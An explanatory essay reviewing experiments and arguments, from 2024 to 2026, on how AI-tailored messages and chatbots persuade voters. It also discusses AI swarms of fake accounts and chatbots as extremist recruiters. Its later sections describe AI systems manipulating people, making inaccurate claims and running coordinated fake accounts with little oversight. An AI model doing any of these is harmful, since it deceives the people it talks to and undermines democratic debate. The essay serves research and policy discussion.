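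| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Untailored | Tailored to wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

GPT-4 persuaded people on every issue except renewable energy, which most already supported. But tailored messages did significantly worse than untailored ones on China and NATO, and no better on the other two issues. Averaged over all four issues, they did 1.37 points worse, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.226). That p-value implies that the true effect of tailoring is probably between a loss of 3.6 points and a gain of 0.8. Using more facts didn't reliably make messages more persuasive.

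If Hackenburg and Margetts had compared matched messages only with mismatched ones, tailoring would have appeared to make GPT-4's messages 55 percent more persuasive, almost exactly the figure for the beauty ads.

They suggested that the best argument on an issue may be the same for most people. Alternatively, GPT-4 may represent the beliefs of a group such as young Democrats too crudely, and so write for a stereotype. They thought later models or other methods might do better, and described their result as a lower bound.

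Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected in a letter to the journal that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough. They also argued that a null result was "expected" from simple demographic facts, because their own research used richer psychological characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with the first point, since participants had barely noticed the tailoring. They called the second "puzzling" because party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and campaigns actually have this information. They added that they had measured attitudes directly, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited.

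Demographic tailoring mostly changes the reasons a message gives, so a nurse might read about hospitals and a farmer about exports. Personality tailoring mostly changes the tone, so the same reason sounds adventurous to one reader and reassuring to another. Campaigns can get many demographic facts from voter files, but they have to infer personality.

Teeny and Matz are right that the experiment didn't test personality, the main subject of van der Linden's argument. But it did test what happens when writing a separate message for each person becomes nearly free, and the untailored messages did at least as well as the tailored ones. A campaign hoping to get better results by using personality would also have to do without the questionnaire that Simchon and colleagues used, and the effect could then disappear, as it did in the Dutch follow-up study. A 2026 article, *The Promise of Generative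 AI for Personalized Persuasion*, offers a framework for classifying studies by such choices, including the source of the personal information.

### Warnings and inoculation

One obvious response to van der Linden's worry about hidden targeting is to tell people when it happens. Fabio Carrella tested this with Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025). Across three studies, they recruited 1,767 people who scored in the top or bottom 30 percent for openness. Each person rated ten ads matched to their level of openness and five that were not. A warning popped up on half of the matched ads, and participants had to close it. In the later studies, the warning was that the ad seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

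Without the warning, matched ads scored between 0.15 and 0.22 points higher than the others on the five-point scale. The warning lowered the matched ads' ratings by 0.03 points in the first two studies and 0.06 in the third. Carrella and colleagues treat these drops as practically zero because they fall within a margin of 0.126 points, a tenth of a standard deviation. That margin is generous, since the matched ads' whole advantage was not much larger. In an average of the three studies that gives more weight to the more precise ones, the warning removed about 0.04 of the 0.18-point advantage, or roughly a quarter.

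Van der Linden is probably right that people struggle to resist targeting they can't see, but most of the effect remains when they can see it. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that the ad suited them. They also note that participants knew the researchers were using their survey answers. A voter who learned that a campaign had secretly inferred their personality might react more strongly.

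Van der Linden's preferred remedy is inoculation, or prebunking. People learn in advance that someone may try to manipulate them and see a weakened example of the manipulation, with an explanation of what is wrong with it. His group made an online game for the US Department of Homeland Security that shows how trolls could turn pineapple on pizza into a culture war. According to van der Linden and colleagues, players became better at recognizing such tactics. A popup warns people only once the ad is on the screen and gives them no practice, so its weak effect doesn't show that inoculation fails.

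Inoculation helps people notice misleading techniques such as scapegoating and false choices, but a targeted ad can match someone's personality without using any of them. An honest vaccine ad that suits a cautious reader, for example, contains nothing to refute. Carrella and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who learned about their own personality became better at spotting ads targeted at them, but the study did not measure whether the ads persuaded them less. Lavie-Driver and van der Linden describe a similar gap in a study of ethnic Russians in Germany, where inoculation helped people detect Russian misinformation but did not change their attitudes to the war. Inoculation may well help against targeted lies, but these studies don't show that it removes the advantage of tailoring.

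### The elections of 2024

Van der Linden also forecast in WIRED that AI would undermine elections unless governments seriously limited its use in campaigns. Some governments restricted deepfakes, but in most countries campaigns could still use AI to write messages. Simon and Altay reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They conclude that the predicted large effects did not happen, and that older influences such as politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more.

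One of their reasons is that AI lowers the cost of writing an ad but not the cost of showing it to voters, who already see too many. Advertisers spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta ads in the 2024 American presidential election. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* argues that distribution is also the main bottleneck for misinformation.

Campaigns also made little use of AI for tailoring. Simon and Altay cite a report by the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs, which found that most campaign teams used AI for small jobs such as drafting emails and managing events, and that many staff didn't know how to do more with it. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sam Jeffers from Who Targets Me*, Jeffers, who monitors political ads, said that even the biggest political advertisers mostly run many variants of an ad for targeting and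 analysis, rather than to customize messages for very small groups.

This record is evidence against the forecast, at least for 2024, but it is weaker evidence about what AI tailoring can do, because hardly anyone tried it. A small effect could also decide a close election without being visible in the results, and van der Linden and colleagues note that margins of under 3 percent decide nearly a quarter of elections. Simon and Altay's better evidence for expecting little from wider use is an earlier field experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues. It exposed 1.7 million persuadable American voters to an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and had only a tiny effect on who turned out to vote.

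The European Union has since limited the targeting rather than the AI. Under its political advertising regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, online advertisers may use personal data to target political ads only with the person's explicit consent. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions.

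## Persuasive chatbots and AI swarms, May 2025 to December 2026

The 2024 experiments tested messages that people read once and could not reply to. In a conversation, an AI system can adapt its arguments to what a person says, even without stored data about them. Several experiments published from May 2025 measured how much such data adds to the persuasiveness of a conversation.

### Debates with GPT-4

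An early result supported van der Linden. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

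When GPT-4 had the facts, the odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's view were 81 percent higher than when two people debated without them. But that figure combines the advantage of GPT-4 over a human with the advantage of having the facts. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were already 22 percent higher than a human's, though that difference could be due to chance. The effect of the facts alone is therefore

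1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

or 49 percent higher odds. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and the p-value of 0.04 implies that the true increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 117 percent. Human debaters gained nothing measurable from the same facts.

GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without the facts. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts changed which issues it raised.

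Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) published *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* the same month. In their two studies, however, neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

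The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their written reason for it. They also trained models on past conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party. In the third method, a second model used the same data to choose the most promising of several draft replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and none of the methods added more than one point. Other changes to the chatbot did more:

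| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Asking the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A second model choosing the replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The 0.43-point gain from personal information had a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the information did help. But the gain was only about 5 percent of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation moved opinions. When the researchers compared prompts, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.30 points, so the gain from personal information was roughly equal to that from one or two more claims. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument to fit the listener's values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it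 could.

Telling the newer GPT-4o to use information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate to 62 percent, from 78 percent under other prompts.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, then rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100. The two groups ended up 2.9 points further apart than their initial views would predict. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the gap was about 10 points. These gaps combine the effects of chatbots supporting opposing candidates, so each chatbot's own effect was smaller. Science in Poland reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the Trump chatbot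 moved potential Harris voters by 2.3.

The American chatbots were given each participant's initial preference and tailored their arguments to it. In Poland the researchers also tested a version without personalization, which shrank the gap by 1.6 points. That could easily be chance (p = 0.49), and the true contribution of personalization could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 6.0. Telling the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence shrank the gap by 7.7 points in Poland and 5.9 in Canada. The experiment therefore shows that facts matter a great deal, but it is too small to rule out an effect of personalization.

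Another of its results supports tailoring. Among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal candidate in Poland, those who talked to a personalized chatbot arguing for him rated themselves 4.4 points more likely to vote than those who talked to one arguing for his rival. This difference disappeared without personalization. The rival's supporters showed no such increase even with personalization, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment before concluding much from this result.

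### Faster than a champion debater

Until 2025 it was unclear whether AI persuaded people better than humans did. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies and found practically no difference. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reported a clear lead for newer models across 18,978 conversations. On British policy issues, AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

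The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had by then received eight hours of coaching. The restriction cut the number of factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

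Hackenburg and colleagues give several possible reasons why chatbots are more persuasive when they make more claims. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might make a case look strong. More claims also make people more likely to hear the argument they are most receptive to, which would explain why a chatbot can be highly persuasive and still gain little from tailoring its arguments to each person.

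Suppose that any one argument has a 10 percent chance of convincing a given person, and that a good profile raises this to 15 percent by helping the chatbot choose. If each argument works independently, the chance *q* of success per argument gives

chance that at least one of *k* arguments works = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

| Arguments | Untailored | Tailored | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 50% |
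| 12 | 72% | 86% | 20% |
| 37 | 98% | 99.8% | 2% |

These numbers are invented, and real arguments overlap. But a chatbot with room for 37 arguments hardly needs to guess which one will work, unlike a campaign with room for only one. This might also help explain why personal data helped more in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, who limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. It can't be the whole explanation, because tailoring didn't improve the 200-word messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's 2024 experiment, which were also short.

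A second reason is that a chatbot adapts even without a profile. Someone who opposes a policy because of its cost will probably say so, and the chatbot can then talk about cost. Kogan's customers had to guess people's traits, but in a conversation people volunteer what matters to them, and the chatbot can ask if they don't. The 0.43 points measure only what stored information adds to this adaptation. In the simplest of the three methods, the model received the participant's opinion and the reason for it, much of which would probably have come out in the first few replies.

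These experiments suggest that profiles add little to a conversation, but they don't show that adapting to people is useless. Adapting may be part of why conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than single messages from the same models. But the conversations also gave people more to read, and to separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a chatbot that gave just as much information but ignored the replies. The human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts, which hints that adapting matters less than one might think.

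Neither Salvi and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2025 study, supplied the AI with participants' personality scores. Salvi and colleagues predict that such scores would produce stronger effects than demographic facts, but accurate scores would be as hard to get for a chatbot as for any advertiser.

### Chatbots as recruiters

Van der Linden also warned about uses of AI beyond election ads. In their November 2025 article on extremism, Lavie-Driver and van der Linden argue that chatbots could act as "scalable recruiters" for extremist groups. Recruitment depends on trust, which human recruiters build slowly, a few people at a time. A chatbot could befriend many people at once, imitate how members of their group talk, and adapt its story to each person's vulnerabilities, such as loneliness or a sense of injustice. Lavie-Driver and van der Linden cite a study by Baele and colleagues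 in which AI-written imitations of extremist texts fooled academic experts.

They cite Simchon and colleagues' estimate of people persuaded per 100,000, which comes from ratings of ads, as evidence that tailoring itself works. They don't discuss the much smaller benefit of personalization that Hackenburg and colleagues had reported in July. That finding weakens the general case for tailoring, but it has little bearing on recruitment. The participants in these experiments talked to a stranger about policy for a few minutes, while a recruiter might talk to a lonely person every day for months. People also confide more in a friend than in a stranger, so a chatbot that became a friend would have more to adapt to. Hackenburg and colleagues left open in 2026 whether persuasion builds up over repeated conversations. The recruiting chatbot is a plausible danger, but getting someone to join takes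 much more than convincing text.

### Swarms

In January 2026, van der Linden co-wrote a policy article in Science with 21 others, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., 2026). It defines an AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal, and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post similar text at similar times, which helped platforms find them. A swarm could vary its accounts' slang, opinions and posting times.

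Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms that map social networks, find communities with particular beliefs and write to each community in its own style. Tailoring messages to groups in this way avoids the main weakness of Cambridge Analytica's method, because a community's beliefs are visible in what its members post.

They also write that swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests". An A/B test shows two versions of a message to comparable people and keeps the one that does better. Working America succeeded with a similar approach, but it asked voters whether they had changed their minds. A swarm would mostly measure likes, replies and clicks, which can be misleading. In the beauty campaign, matching ads to personality raised purchases without raising clicks.

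Detecting small differences in persuasion also takes many people. An ordinary test needs about 39,000 readers for each version to have an 80 percent chance of telling a message that persuades 51 percent of readers from one that persuades 50 percent. A million such tests would need 78 billion readings, and each reader would have to reveal their opinion. More efficient methods would need fewer, but a swarm would still learn what gets attention much faster than what changes votes.

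The group's argument about fake consensus doesn't have this problem. Thousands of accounts could express the same view in unconnected communities and like each other's posts, making an unpopular opinion seem widespread. People are often influenced by what others appear to think, and AI makes it easy to simulate many independent speakers. The argument doesn't require a tailored message to beat a good general one, which may be why David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and Christopher Summerfield could sign the article, although each had worked on experiments in which personalization made little or no measurable difference.

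The group calls these harms "conditional claims that may materialize", especially on platforms that reward coordinated posting and engagement over authenticity. It adds that people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news. It acknowledges that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the campaign's content. The group thinks AI could run such a campaign faster and at lower cost than people did. But cheaper posts alone would not reach the other 99 percent, so the forecast depends heavily on swarms being better at getting into communities.

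Two months earlier, Lavie-Driver and van der Linden had drawn a different lesson from the same Russian campaign. They granted that its effectiveness was debated, but cited research in which the campaign's output predicted Trump's polling figures. That correlation could also arise if the Russians posted more when Trump was already doing well, or if the same news drove both. The article on swarms is more careful on this point.

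### Getting people to listen

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (September 2026), Felix Simon, who had reviewed the 2024 elections with Altay, accepts that AI can persuade people but argues that getting their attention is harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is only 25% to 52% because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

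The experiments avoided this problem by paying their participants, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that those in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 2 percent agree to a conversation. Lin and colleagues found that, in the United States and Canada, talking to a chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for its candidate by 1.4 to 7.2 percentage points. For 2,000 conversations, that means 28 to 144 votes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect on preferences remained after a month. If the same share of the votes lasted, the campaign would gain 9 to 48.

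The effects shrink further over longer periods. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI had also been much better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

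The best reply to Simon is that elections can be very close and that chatbots already have a large audience. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote, and note that even this can matter in a close race. A campaign could also do better than the 2 percent in the example, or save its conversations for the last week. And hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so no campaign has to win their attention. A company that controlled a popular chatbot could influence them by choosing which positions the chatbot argued for. That is a serious possibility, but it is quite different from van der Linden's picture of campaigns and foreign states sending tailored propaganda.

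Covert use is also hard to observe. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Researchers can study political ads because platforms archive them, but a voter who argues with a convincing fake account has no reason to report it. The lack of documented effects is therefore weaker evidence against the influence of swarms than against that of targeted ads. It isn't evidence that swarms work either, because an undetected swarm would leave the same record as one that nobody reads. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor accounts continuously for unusual coordination and let the public audit the results. Even imperfect monitoring could start to show how many people the swarms reach, and whether they are still mostly the same 1 percent.
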